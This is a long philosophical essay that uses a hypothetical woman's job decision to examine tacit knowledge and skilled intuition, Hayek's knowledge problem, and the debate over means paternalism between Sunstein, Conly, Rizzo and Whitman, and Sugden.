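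People get signs of how they are doing, such as waking up tired, dreading Monday, or looking forward to seeing a friend. How much these signs reveal depends on what well-being is. For hedonists, such feelings are close to being well-being itself, at least in the short term. Objective-list theorists would treat them as partial evidence of it. If Ruth's job is pleasant but wastes her abilities, she could stay in it for twenty years without noticing anything wrong.

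Farmers also have many harvests to learn from. After forty springs, a grower has tried early and late planting in both wet and dry years. Ruth will be forty-six only once, and whichever job she chooses, she won't see how the other would have gone.

This makes it difficult to tell who is good at living. Swartwood, a philosopher who thinks wisdom is a skill, remarks in a paper on measuring wisdom that a chess player who has beaten only inexperienced six-year-olds has a poor claim to expertise. He adds that in some fields the supposed experts do no better than novices or people using simple aids. An uncle with a reputation for wisdom may have earned it by being calm or lucky.

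### Daily matters and rare choices

Kahneman and Klein's article explains when to trust intuition, even if the person cannot explain it. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, and Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, but they agreed that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and people must have enough opportunity to learn them, which requires practice and good feedback.

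Burning buildings meet the first condition, since there are probably early signs that a floor is about to collapse, but long-range politics does not. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. A bad intuition can feel exactly like a good one, so people can't tell them apart by how confident they feel.

The article is mainly about professionals, but it notes that anyone can recognise tension or fatigue in a familiar voice on the phone. Ruth has this skill with her father, and it meets both conditions. Other matters in her life meet them to very different degrees.

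| Matter | Practice | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| How much rest she needs | Every day | By the next day, usually |
| Whether her father is having a bad evening | Several times a week | When she arrives |
| When a friend wants company and when to leave her alone | Most weeks | Within days, if the friend is frank |
| Whom to marry | Once or twice in a life | Over years, with no view of the alternatives |
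| Whether to emigrate | Usually never before | Over years, and the country left behind changes too |

So people's untaught sense of how to live deserves a good deal of trust in the upper rows and much less in the lower ones. Ruth's job offer belongs near the bottom, so even if she feels sure she would be happy in the other city, that feeling is poor evidence that she would be.

Frequent practice is not enough, however. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environments" for settings in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true. Similarly, a man who suspects that his friends find him dull may stop calling them, and when they stop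 calling him, he concludes that he was right. People can also misjudge what helps them rest, since a drink at midnight relaxes them at once but spoils their sleep hours later.

Rare choices usually have some familiar parts. Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" when people are skilled at some parts of a job and not at others, which they think is usual. Ruth has never emigrated or even moved, but she knows well how a week of evenings alone affects her temper. A couple who live together before marrying get practice in much of what marriage involves. Trying out a way of life, as Mill recommended, helps partly because it turns one large forecast into many small judgements with prompt feedback.

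Even if Ruth's intuition about the move is weak, a professional's may not be better. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau, which found that experienced livestock judges, accountants and test pilots performed well, while experienced clinical psychologists, personnel selectors and college admissions officers performed badly. The work of the second group is closer to predicting how someone's life will turn out. A record of how a large number of similar moves turned out might help Ruth more, but it would be statistics rather than anyone's skill.

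### Whether wisdom is an expert skill

Several philosophers have argued that wisdom is a skill, not just like one. Julia Annas, in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), compared virtue to building or playing the piano. Learners begin by copying a teacher, but they must come to understand the teacher's reasons, and eventually they act well in their own way. On her view, a skill differs from a knack because skilled people can explain what they are doing. So someone can hold that living well is a skill and still deny that the knowledge it involves is mostly tacit. Hubert Dreyfus, by contrast, held that real experts respond without rules or deliberation. *Knowing more than we can tell*, a paper in *Social Theory and Practice*, finds problems in both accounts. It treats virtue as a skill of perception and argues that there are important limits to how far people can put that skill into words.

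Swartwood makes the fullest comparison with fire commanders in *Wisdom as an Expert Skill*. He describes wisdom as understanding how to conduct oneself, all things considered. A person has this understanding if, across many situations, she can identify reliably and not by luck which features call for which response. Like fire commanders' decisions, choices about how to live are complex and take practice to carry out, so Swartwood argues that wisdom is the same kind of achievement as the commanders' expertise. Since expert decision-making combines intuition with deliberation and reflection, wisdom must too. He also thinks that real people, unlike perfectly wise ones, must know how to overcome their own fear, fatigue and temptation.

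A fire commander, however, already knows that the fire should be put out. Swartwood begins with someone who already cares about the right things and needs to act accordingly, and he assumes that the good life is the life of virtue. His argument strongly supports the claim that Ruth draws on a skill in dealing with her father, but gives less support to the claim that she could use skill to decide how much her career should matter. *Wisdom: A Skill Theory* considers this objection and replies that experts can and should deliberate about final ends. For Stichter (2023), the main task of practical wisdom is to examine one's present conception of a flourishing life, which may be corrupt, and doing so may take several related skills. It seems right that people can reason about their ends. But Kahneman and Klein's conditions are hardest to meet in such reasoning, because a person who has chosen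 the wrong ends may see no prompt sign of the mistake.

Aristotle denied that practical wisdom is an art, his word for skill in making things. A pianist who hits a wrong note on purpose is still a good pianist, perhaps a better one than someone who hits it by accident, but a man who ruins his life on purpose does not show wisdom by it. Aristotle added that people can forget other things they have learned but not practical wisdom. Ryle made a similar point in a 1958 essay, observing that skills get rusty but nobody says he has forgotten the difference between right and wrong. He concluded that knowing the difference involves caring about it. So although Ryle did more than any other philosopher to make know-how respectable, he did not think it covered everything in a good life. In *Moral expertise*, Driver (2013) defends moral expertise against Ryle's doubts by comparing it with expertise in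 a language. On her account, people are experts only by contrast with somebody else, so Ruth may be an expert on her own life compared with an official but a novice compared with her sister.

### Learning from others

Neither Aristotle nor Scott makes each individual the authority on his or her own good. Scott's farmers learned most of what they knew from parents and neighbours. He describes a Malaysian villager, Mat Isa, who saved a mango tree from red ants by luring black ants into dried palm leaves and placing the leaves at its foot. Mat Isa's older neighbours also knew a good deal about ants, and people remembered that something like this had worked before. Scott calls such a community a "living, oral reference library", holding more observations than any one person could collect. Similarly, Ruth learned to look after a proud old man partly by watching her mother do it for her grandfather.

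A captain entering a strange port hands the ship to a local pilot, who knows the port's tides and sandbars. The captain has as much at stake as anyone on board and more right to command than the pilot, but lacks the pilot's local knowledge. Ruth will be in the same position if she moves, because people who have lived in the other city for years will know better than she does how newcomers make friends there. The fact that this knowledge is local is then a reason for her to take advice, but from those residents rather than from a ministry.

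Scott admits that mētis is "not democratically distributed". Guilds, religious orders and men in general have kept some of it to themselves. A practice may also serve someone other than the person who follows it. People in Ruth's town may know very well how to raise devoted daughters, but that knowledge may have served fathers and brothers better than it served the daughters. Scott thinks conservatives such as Oakeshott overlook how much reason many people have had to despise the past. These points are a serious difficulty for anyone who treats a community's customs as stored knowledge of what is good for its members.

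Aristotle thought that many people have no practical wisdom. He argued that only good people can have it, because vice distorts a person's view of what is worth pursuing. In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people ruled by their feelings get no benefit from studying how to live, whatever their age. In the *Politics* he claims that slaves cannot deliberate and that women's deliberation lacks authority, which shows how easily those already in power can use the doctrine to their advantage. He also thought that a person's own good may be impossible without a household and a state, so knowing it requires more than knowing one's private feelings.

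Aristotle saw that people who lack practical wisdom might simply obey those who have it, just as sick people follow their doctors without studying medicine. Part of his answer is that people who do the right thing on instruction are not yet good, because to be good they must choose it themselves and for its own sake. If he is right, Ruth has a reason to make her own decision even when her sister would make a better one. That reason comes from what a good life consists of, so it would remain even if someone else knew everything about Ruth's life.

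## Hayek's knowledge problem and whether it extends from economic facts to people's ends

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody could know everything a central planner would need to know about an economy. He made this argument in a dispute, which Ludwig von Mises began in 1920, over whether a socialist state could use its resources sensibly without market prices. Hayek was writing about raw materials, labour and shipping, so his argument doesn't obviously extend to what people want from their lives.

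### Who has the data

Hayek (1937), in *Economics and knowledge*, objected to how economists used the word "given". They derived equilibrium, a state in which everyone's plans fit together, from "given" data about tastes, resources and techniques. This makes sense for one person, because the data are the facts as she knows them or believes them to be, and her actions are in equilibrium if they all belong to one plan. But when economists moved on to a whole society, they treated the data as objective facts that everybody knew. If everybody knows everything relevant, their plans fit together by definition, so this assumption doesn't explain how they come to fit together.

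Hayek thought the central problem of economics was how people who each hold only bits of knowledge come to make plans that match. He called this the problem of the division of knowledge and used house-building as an example. Brickmakers and plumbers prepare materials for a certain number of houses, and buyers save for a certain number. If the numbers match, they can all carry out their plans, even though none of them knows all the others' plans. Hayek admitted that he could say little about how people learn what they need to know.

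Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, turned this into an argument against central planning. A planner who knew all the available resources and techniques and everyone's preferences would face only a problem of logic. In the solution, the rate at which one good can replace another without loss is the same in every use. Suppose factory A could maintain its output with one tonne less tin if it got two more tonnes of aluminium, while factory B could maintain its output with three tonnes less aluminium if it got one more tonne of tin. If B gives A two tonnes of aluminium for a tonne of tin, both factories can make as much as before and a tonne of aluminium is left over. When the rates are equal, no such swap saves anything.

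The planner would need these rates for every factory and household, including the rate at which Ruth would exchange a free evening for money. Hayek claims that no single mind ever has all this information, which exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people.

### Time, place and tin

Hayek granted that a well-chosen committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. A central office could receive such facts only as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality, though those differences may matter to the decision. Circumstances also change daily. The shipper could easily report which steamers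 have room, but they might have sailed before a ministry acted on the report. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

The man on the spot, however, knows little about the rest of the economy. Hayek argues that prices give him the information he needs, and uses tin as an example. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Ruth's building firm uses solder, which is mostly tin, for its plumbing work. She sees the higher invoices, and her employer switches some jobs to joints that need no solder. Other firms do the same, so the substitutes become scarcer too, and then so do the substitutes for those. Tens of thousands of people use less tin, although perhaps only a handful know why. Neither Ruth nor her employer needs to know what made tin scarcer.

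### Lange's computer

Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, proposed in the 1930s that planners could imitate the market. They would announce prices, then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus until supply and demand balanced. About thirty years later, he thought this process was unnecessary because a computer could solve the equations for these prices in less than a second, without the fluctuations of real markets. He acknowledged that some problems might be too large for any computer. He also noted that socialist countries still sold consumer goods to the public, so planners would have to check the computer's forecasts against actual sales.

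The usual Hayekian answer is that faster calculation would not solve the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, even the world's most powerful computer would not help, because planners have no access to the information and some of it does not exist. There is no fact about what a price should be until buyers and sellers discover what they will accept. A shopper may think something costs too much and wait for the price to fall, then see it selling fast and realise that she would rather pay the price than go without.

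The Hayekian claim that the information a planner needs does not exist before people trade is more convincing for some kinds of information than for others. The amount of tin in a warehouse is the same whether or not anyone trades, and a planner with enough scanners could count it. But until a shopper sees goods for sale, there may be no fact about whether she thinks they are worth the price. The claim is therefore most convincing about what people want, although the original dispute was mostly about the use of materials.

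### Hayek on ends

Hayek's 1945 essay already applies the knowledge problem to the weights people give their ends. He described the economic problem as how to make the best use of resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", but he did not investigate how well they know it. In his 1937 essay, he set aside changes of taste and conceded in a note that complete equilibrium would require further assumptions about how well consumers know which goods will satisfy their wants.

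Hayek said more about ends in his later books. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he held that central direction of an economy "presupposes a comprehensive common code of values". An essay published by the Mises Institute explains why. Every plan sacrifices some ends to others, so planners who agree only on "the general welfare" cannot choose between plans without a complete scale of how much each end counts. Suppose the government can pay for either more heart nurses in Ruth's town or faster trains to the city. People may want both and still disagree about how many nurses' visits are worth twenty minutes off the journey.

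This difficulty would remain even if the planner knew exactly how Ruth and everybody else weighed nurses against trains. Their weights differ, so the planner would still have no shared scale to apply. That is a reason not to plan for everyone at once, but it doesn't show that a planner couldn't find out what Ruth wants.

In chapter 2 of *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek rests the case for liberty chiefly on everyone's ignorance of many of the factors on which their "ends and welfare" depend. If people knew everything, including their future wants and how to satisfy their present ones, "there would be little case for liberty". The Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organisation, published much of the argument as *The Case for Freedom* (1960).

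A post on Econlib (2017) replies that Hayek overstated this, since a government could know exactly what people want and still not give it to them. That seems right, and it resembles Mill's point about motive. The objection doesn't refute Hayek's claim about ignorance, but it means someone could reject that claim and still have good reason to oppose paternalism.

### Competition as discovery

Hayek also thought that people are ignorant of their ends. In a free society, he wrote, goals are open, and new ones can begin with a few people and spread to most. He therefore saw competition as a way of discovering things nobody knew beforehand. He included competition between organisations, groups and customs as well as between firms. The essential condition was that no single agency could stop others from trying something different. Perhaps nobody in Ruth's town wanted a Sunday walking group until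 someone started one, and a dozen people found they looked forward to it all week.

This argument gives little support to the view that Ruth knows best. Hayek counted everyone among the ignorant, so Ruth may know no better than a planner what she will come to want. He also valued people's freedom mainly for its benefits to others, who can copy whatever turns out well, so Ruth's move might be a useful experiment for her town even if it made her miserable. And he denied that a claim to freedom depends on any particular freedom being essential to happiness.

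Competition also may not select ways of life that are good for the people who live them. Hayek expected values to survive when the groups that hold them survive. A custom of keeping daughters at home might help a town last for centuries, but that would not show that the daughters lived well. Hayek accepted part of this point, since he thought it was a mistake to infer what people should value from the fact that their values evolved.

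The economist James Buchanan went further in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), arguing that even an omniscient designer could not reproduce the results of a market. Economists often say that a designer who knew everyone's preferences could do so, but Buchanan objected that this assumes people arrive at the market with complete preferences that already settle what they will do. In his view, people form their preferences by choosing. They do not know what they will choose until they face the choice, so the designer could not know it either, unless people have no free will. He concluded that the order of a market is defined only by the process of exchange from which it emerges.

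Buchanan's inference is too quick. Ruth may not know whether she will take the job, while her sister is already sure, correctly, that she will stay. To rule out such cases, Buchanan needs the stronger claim that there is no fact yet about what Ruth will choose. But if there is no such fact, Ruth has no private knowledge of her choice either, so her choice cannot be an example of local knowledge.

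Buchanan did not present the market as a means to well-being either. He wanted economists to stop judging it by any result they could define independently of the market process. In *Hayek and After*, Shearmur (1996) finds a related problem in Hayek, whose case for markets depends broadly on their good consequences. If markets are processes that coordinate people with limited and fallible knowledge, as Hayek describes them, it is hard to see what he can claim about those people's welfare.

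### Applying the argument to Ruth

There is still a good case for extending Hayek's argument to ends, because what Ruth wants has much in common with the knowledge of time and place he described. What a free evening is worth to her changes from week to week. A planner's file might record that she values time with her family, but that entry would lump together evenings when her father needs her and evenings when a visit would annoy him, just as trade statistics lump together different grades of timber. Some of her ends may also appear only once she acts. She might join a choir in the other city and find that it mattered to her more than the job. A ministry working from last year's survey would miss all this, and similar things about millions of other people. Even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who defends some forms of paternalism, takes Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge seriously.

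Ruth's life nevertheless differs from the market for tin in ways that limit the comparison.

#### Income

What people will pay for something depends partly on how much money they have. Suppose an agency near Ruth's father has one carer free at night. Ruth can afford £15 an hour, while a surgeon whose mother needs less help offers £30. The surgeon gets the carer, although Ruth's family would probably benefit more. What each of them is willing and able to pay is a poor guide to how much better their lives would go. Even if they had the same income, their bids would show only what they wanted, and people sometimes want things that do them little good.

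A defender of Hayek can reply that he never claimed prices measure well-being. A price lets Ruth see what she would have to give up, and she can compare that with ends she knows better than the agency does. Governments can also change what people are able to pay, for example by giving money to families who look after a sick relative and letting them decide how to spend it. Shearmur argues that Hayek's case against central planning does not count against pursuing mildly socialist aims through markets in this way, as Hayek's teacher Wieser had favoured. This is a good defence of prices, but it gives them quite a modest role in Ruth's life, because they help her pursue her ends without showing her or anyone else whether those ends are good for her.

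#### Profit and loss

If the new joints leak, Ruth's employer will have to pay for repairs and will see the cost in the accounts. A firm that keeps making such mistakes goes out of business. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes much of the value of markets to this process, since people who misjudge what customers want lose money and learn quickly. Ruth has nothing like a firm's accounts or a farmer's harvest to show her whether she has misjudged what makes her life go well. Hayek noticed that an equilibrium may last only because some people never learn of facts that would have changed their plans. Ruth may have settled into her present job for the same reason.

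The best reply compares Ruth with whoever would decide in her place. She finds out when she is bored, lonely or exhausted. According to the Encyclopedia, officials in large organisations suffer when their superiors discover a mistake, so they have reason to hide it. An official who sent Ruth to the wrong city might never hear how she got on. This reply is strong against most actual bureaucracies, though an agency that had to ask people every year how they were doing and publish the answers would get some of the missing feedback. The reply also shows only that Ruth's feedback is better than an official's, and hers may still be poor.

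#### Using knowledge alone

The shipper's knowledge of half-empty steamers is useful only if somebody with cargo can act on it, whereas Ruth can use her knowledge of how much company she needs without combining it with anybody else's. Hayek says that prices coordinate different people in the same way as "subjective values" help one person coordinate the parts of a plan. Ruth already has those values, however imperfectly she could state them. Hayek's argument about what no single mind can know therefore concerns decisions for many people at once. Ruth's sister, who wants to advise only Ruth, does not need to know the ends of a whole nation.

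Ruth's ends do have to be combined with her father's, because she wants his company and he has plans of his own. If she intends to visit on Sundays, he has to be at home and want to see her, just as the brickmakers need the plumbers to be working on the same number of houses. A father and daughter can usually settle such things by talking, without a price, but a state has to decide for millions of people who compete for the same nurses, trains and houses, so it cannot treat each life separately. Hayek's argument is therefore much stronger against a ministry that tries to plan people's lives than against an interfering relative. It would also be weaker against an algorithm that advised each person separately and allocated nothing between them.

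### Moral knowledge without prices

Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, applies Hayek's argument to moral knowledge inside organisations that make software. He argues that companies that sincerely endorse ethical principles often fail to follow them partly because different people hold the relevant facts. In his main example, an insurer builds a system to set its prices. An engineer knows that it converts customers' addresses into data about their neighbourhoods, which correlate strongly with race and income. The actuaries know that the system will price health and life insurance. The lawyers know that many jurisdictions forbid pricing by race, the marketing team knows that the company has publicly promised fairness, and the managers know that they want to avoid stand-ins for race. Nobody puts these facts together and sees that the company may be charging people by race.

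Companies have rough substitutes for prices when the problem is waste, such as budgets and performance targets, but Gogoll argues that they have nothing comparable for ethical knowledge. If a design choice violates customers' privacy, the company sees no rise in costs that would alert it, at least until the harm becomes public. He also thinks that Hayek's usual remedy, leaving the decision to the person on the spot, would fail. An engineer may see neighbourhood data only as a way to improve predictions. If she recognises the danger and speaks up, her colleagues may discount her warning because they regard her as an expert on code, not ethics.

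Gogoll expresses the result as a formula, G = 1 − U/R, where R is the number of ethically relevant connections between facts in a decision, and U is the number that people recognise and that others take seriously enough to act on. His example has ten connections, and somebody in the company could see six of them. People recognise three of these, and one affects the decision, so the gap, G, is 0.9. He chose the numbers to explain the formula, and the paper offers no measurements of its own.

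The formula does not imply his further claim that removing one obstacle while the others remain would bring no net improvement. If people recognised all six visible connections and others still acted on a third of them, two would affect the decision and the gap would fall to 0.8.

Gogoll writes about what companies owe the people their software affects, not about a person's own good, but his point about the missing price also applies to Ruth. Her sister may have noticed that overtime makes her short-tempered, her father may privately hope that she takes the job, and a former colleague who moved to the other city may remember how lonely the first year was. Ruth can't learn these facts from a price. She will have to ask, or they will have to tell her, and she may still dismiss what her father says because she thinks he is just being brave.

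## The view that outsiders can correct people's choices by their own standards

Ruth may dismiss advice that would get her what she wants. Some economists, lawyers and philosophers conclude that a government could sometimes do more than advise her. They accept that people's ends are their own, and don't claim to know how much her father's company should matter to her. But they deny that her choices reliably reveal or serve those ends. If she wants a comfortable retirement but never gets round to joining a pension scheme, a planner who enrols her serves an end she already has.

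Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, calls correcting people's choices by their own standards means paternalism, and compares it to a GPS device that guides drivers to a destination they have chosen. Ends paternalism would choose the destination for them. The case for means paternalism rests largely on research into systematic errors of choice, which economists call behavioural biases.

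### Present bias, limited attention and inertia

People with present bias give extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose Ruth counts anything in the future at only 70 per cent of its value, and is choosing between a petrol car and a hybrid that costs £2,000 more but will save her £2,500 in fuel. In the showroom she compares £2,000 today with 0.7 × £2,500, or £1,750, and buys the petrol car. If she had thought about it a year earlier, the price and the savings would both have been in the future, so she would have compared £1,400 with £1,750 and planned to buy the hybrid. She would then have dropped the plan when the time came to pay, despite having learned nothing new about either car.

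Limited attention leads people to overlook things they would care about if they noticed them. Ruth might book a hotel room for £80 because she missed a £25 cleaning fee in the small print, and pass over one that costs £95 in all. If both hotels had shown the full price, she would have picked the £95 room.

Inertia leads people to keep whatever option they get by doing nothing. An employer may enrol workers in a pension scheme unless they opt out, or enrol only those who opt in. Many workers stay with whichever default the employer chose, although the scheme is the same either way and their plans for old age are unlikely to depend on the design of a form.

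Given such findings, Sunstein amends Mill's claim that people are the best judges of what will promote their own well-being. He thinks outsiders should presume this only to the extent that people are well informed and free of biases.

He also points out that the line between means and ends is hard to draw. The economist Douglas Bernheim imagines Norma, who wants an apple and picks a box that turns out to contain a pear. She has clearly chosen the wrong means. But Norma may want the apple only because she wants a good snack, and the snack only because she wants a good afternoon. If Ruth's end is "a good life", then her job, her town and even her visits to her father are all means to it, and an official could overrule her on any of them while claiming to respect her ends. Means paternalism restrains officials only if they describe people's ends in some detail, as the people themselves would.

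### Conly's case for coercion

Many who accept means paternalism want to keep it gentle. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made their names by defending nudges, which steer people without forbidding any option, such as a default that workers can leave. The philosopher Sarah Conly argued in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that governments should often go further and use force. Her argument is roughly this:

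1. People regularly choose means that defeat their own long-term ends, and warnings and education often fail to prevent it.
2. Freedom to choose is valuable mostly because it helps people get what they want, so it loses much of its value where it has the opposite effect.
3. Respecting people means treating them according to the abilities they actually have, and nobody is as rational as the liberal tradition supposes.
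4. So a government may forbid a choice that would defeat the chooser's own ends.

Conly sets four conditions for banning a choice. The choice must run against people's long-term ends, the law must actually prevent it, the law's benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, and no other measure may prevent the choice more efficiently. She thinks a ban on cigarettes would meet these conditions. She objects to nudges because they manipulate people and still let many of them fail to reach their ends.

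Conly's argument works well for trans fats, artificial fats that damage the heart. Hardly anyone wants to eat them for their own sake, and cooks can replace them with something that tastes much the same. Cigarettes are a harder case, because some smokers enjoy smoking and may have decided that it is worth the risk. Conly can call this decision a mistake only if she knows how those smokers weigh pleasure against years of life, and her first condition assumes that somebody can find this out.

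### Sunstein's five questions

In *Hayekian behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2021) proposes that planners learn people's own standards by studying what people choose under good conditions, rather than by consulting the planners' own values. He gives planners five questions to ask.

1. What do consistent choosers choose? Some workers join a savings plan whether the form is opt-in or opt-out, while others follow the default. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the choices of the consistent workers indicate what the others want.
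2. What do informed choosers choose? An experimenter can tell some buyers what each product will cost to run and see whether they buy differently.
3. What do active choosers choose? If most people join a programme when they have to make a choice, and few do otherwise, inertia or inattention probably kept the rest out.
4. What do people choose when they are free of biases such as present bias and unrealistic optimism? An experimenter might make the future savings from an efficient appliance vivid enough to offset the pull of a low price.
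5. What do people choose when they take a broad view and pay attention? A regulator could display hidden fees prominently and see what people buy then.

Sunstein calls the approach Hayekian because it relies on the knowledge in people's choices and reflects distrust of planners' opinions. But using any of the five questions means assuming that the people who choose under good conditions want roughly what everyone else wants, which he acknowledges may be false.

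### Fuel economy

Sunstein's main example is the American rule that makes manufacturers sell more fuel-efficient cars. He cites an estimate that such a standard is at least six to fourteen times less cost-effective than a fuel tax at cutting petrol use. The government's case for the rule therefore depended on savings to drivers. Under President Obama, the Department of Transportation projected benefits of $633 billion over 15 years. Drivers' savings on fuel made up $529 billion of this, or 84 per cent, and lower carbon dioxide emissions only $49 billion.

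Buyers could have had those savings without the rule by choosing efficient cars. If they preferred more powerful cars and knew what they were giving up, much of the $529 billion is not a real gain to them. The rule makes them better off only if they were making a mistake, and the five questions should show whether they were.

A test of consistency would check whether buyers choose the same car no matter how the label describes its fuel use. They might not, because miles per gallon is a confusing measure. Over 10,000 miles, going from 10 to 20 miles per gallon saves 500 gallons, while going from 20 to 40 saves only 250. But Sunstein cites no study that separates consistent car buyers from the rest.

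Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel tested directly whether informed people choose differently, by giving people information about fuel costs and later looking at which cars they bought. According to Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, the experimenters expressed the savings in concrete terms, such as trips to Hawaii, and made people pass a quiz to show they understood. The information had no significant effect on what they bought.

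The question about active choosers helps little here, since people rarely acquire a new car by doing nothing.

The evidence on bias is divided. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues studied car prices after two manufacturers admitted in 2012 that they had overstated the fuel economy of some models. The cars had not changed, so any change in their prices should show how much buyers cared about the rating. Buyers valued each extra dollar of future fuel costs at only 15 to 38 cents, which looks like present bias. Other studies found that buyers adjust their choices when petrol prices change, which suggests that they pay close attention to fuel costs.

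On attention, Sunstein mentions a study in which many buyers chose a standard car when a hybrid would have saved them money, and the researchers found no other feature that justified the choice. But participants in Allcott and Knittel's experiment had to pay attention to pass the quiz, and they still did not buy more efficient cars.

These answers do not show that the rule makes drivers better off. The best-controlled evidence on information and attention counts against that claim, while the studies of prices and hybrids suggest that some buyers do make mistakes. The questions are still useful because they show which findings would settle whether drivers benefit.

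### What a policymaker would have to know

The economists Rizzo and Whitman think Sunstein takes for granted knowledge that is hard to get. They list what planners would need to know before they could expect to improve on people's own decisions. The table applies their list to a tax on sugary drinks.

| What the planner must know | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| True preferences | The tax should move people towards what they would drink with full information and enough willpower |
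| The extent of bias | Too high a tax makes people drink less than they really want |
| Self-correction | Some people already keep cola out of the house |
| Counteracting behaviour | People who drink less sugar may eat more |
| Effects on self-control | People who rely on the tax may get less practice in controlling themselves |
| Interacting biases | One bias may already cancel out another |
| Differences between people | Everyone pays the same tax, whatever their biases |

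An outsider can't easily see how people correct themselves. A woman who eats dessert on Saturday may seem to be breaking her diet even though her plan allows dessert at weekends. People also discuss decisions with family and friends, and Rizzo and Whitman cite evidence that small groups show less bias than individuals. So biases that psychologists find in a laboratory may have much less effect in everyday life.

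A policy that seems to be working can fail because people offset its effect with other behaviour. Rizzo and Whitman say there is no reliable evidence that people lose weight when they drink fewer sugary drinks, perhaps because they make up the calories elsewhere.

They cite an experiment in which people who practised self-control for two weeks then did better in an unrelated area. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a joint study by 23 laboratories in 2016 failed to reproduce the central finding of that line of research.

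Biases can offset each other. Suppose Ruth is studying for an accountancy exam. Present bias makes her put off the work, but she also overestimates how much the qualification will raise her pay, so she studies about as much as she should. If an adviser corrects only her view of the pay, she will study too little. A planner who corrects one error can therefore leave people worse off if he doesn't know about the others.

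Rizzo and Whitman use the same points against the five questions. A worker who follows a pension default may reasonably take it as her employer's recommendation, so she is not being inconsistent. Well-informed savers tend to earn more, and a poorly paid worker might decline to save even if she knew as much as they do. Active choosing removes inertia but leaves other biases in place, and removing present bias alone also leaves other biases. Because attention is always limited, an analyst can always claim that informed buyers who refuse the efficient car weren't paying enough attention.

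The objection about attention identifies a real danger, because planners who count only the choices they agree with as attentive are imposing their own values. They could avoid this by deciding in advance what counts as enough attention, as Allcott and Knittel did with their quiz, and then accepting the result.

### Which choice is the mistake

Much of the evidence for bias consists of conflicting choices. A year before buying her car, Ruth would have planned to get the hybrid, but in the showroom she chose the petrol car. Rizzo and Whitman point out that she may see the two situations as different, or may not have made up her mind. Even if she is being irrational, the conflict does not show which judgement is wrong. She would be consistent if she always weighed fuel savings as patiently as she did in her plan, as impatiently as she did in the showroom, or with any fixed degree of patience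 in between.

Planners usually side with the patient judgement because it seems calmer. But when Ruth made her plan, she may have overlooked how hard it would be to find an extra £2,000 in the month she bought the car. To show that the showroom choice was the mistake, a planner needs further evidence, such as signs that Ruth regrets it or had tried to commit herself to the hybrid.

People also err in different directions. Rizzo and Whitman cite a study by Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman in which 29 per cent of people were present-biased about money, while 37 per cent were future-biased, meaning more patient about immediate rewards than about later ones. For food, 15 per cent were present-biased and 7 per cent future-biased. A policy that pushed everyone to save more might help the 29 per cent but move the 37 per cent further from what they want. Planners could not solve this by treating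 demographic groups separately, because biases varied more within those groups than between them.

Some of these people may have answered carelessly, since random answers produce conflicts in both directions. The true share with either bias might then be smaller. That would not help the planner much, because he still could not tell from the answers who needed correcting.

### Sugden's charge and Sunstein's rejoinder

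The economist Robert Sugden has a more basic objection. *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?* (Sugden, 2021) calls Sunstein's approach "constructivist", Hayek's word for the belief that reason provides a fixed standard by which planners can judge and redesign institutions. Hayek favoured rules that had grown up through trial and error and that nobody fully understood. His knowledge problem is that people's behaviour may be rational in ways the planner doesn't see, whereas in Sunstein's version the planner knows something individuals don't, and only the planner sees how their behaviour is irrational. Sugden also doubts that people have underlying preferences for a planner to recover.

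He offers another explanation of the 15 to 38 cents. A buyer knows more about a car's fuel use than its official rating. She may have driven similar cars or heard from friends who own one, and she may know that she drives more gently than most people. She may also distrust official ratings, especially after manufacturers have admitted that some were wrong. If so, she has good reason to respond only partly when a rating changes, and her small response does not show that she neglects the future.

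Sunstein (2021) replied to his critics in *'Come on, man!' On errors, choice, and Hayekian behavioral economics*. He argues that if he buys an apple thinking it is an orange, he has made an error, and nobody needs a theory of underlying preferences to see it. He calls Sugden's account of the car buyer an "explainawaytion", the economist Matthew Rabin's term for a clever rational story that nobody has tested. He accepts that tacit knowledge matters but warns against using it to explain away any awkward finding. He does not contest the charge that he had not dealt with Rizzo and Whitman's list, because that was not the purpose of his essay. He finds the evidence on fuel economy unclear, though he thinks the suspicion of bias has significant support.

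The apple is a good example of an error that an outsider can identify, but only because the buyer will agree as soon as he opens the bag. Drivers rarely get such a check on their choice, since they never see what the other car would have cost them. Sugden's explanation is untested, but researchers could test it. If he is right, buyers should respond more strongly to the rating of an entirely new model, about which they know little else. Until someone tests this, the 15 to 38 cents are weak evidence of either bias or tacit knowledge.

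Sunstein also says that the Hayekian approach is not his own view. He thinks people's welfare is what counts, so he would not let their choices decide the matter even under good conditions. He would therefore sometimes overrule people's ends as well as their means, and the five questions describe a more modest paternalism than the one he accepts.

### Whether experts have general knowledge

Rizzo and Whitman grant, for the sake of argument, that planners have general scientific knowledge and lack only local knowledge. Festré and Østbye do not grant that planners have this general knowledge. They point out that, on Polanyi's view, experts' knowledge is also partly tacit, and they argue that an expert's findings about bias cannot be more general than local knowledge. An experiment shows how certain people behaved in a certain setting, and planners go beyond that evidence when they apply the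 result to everyone.

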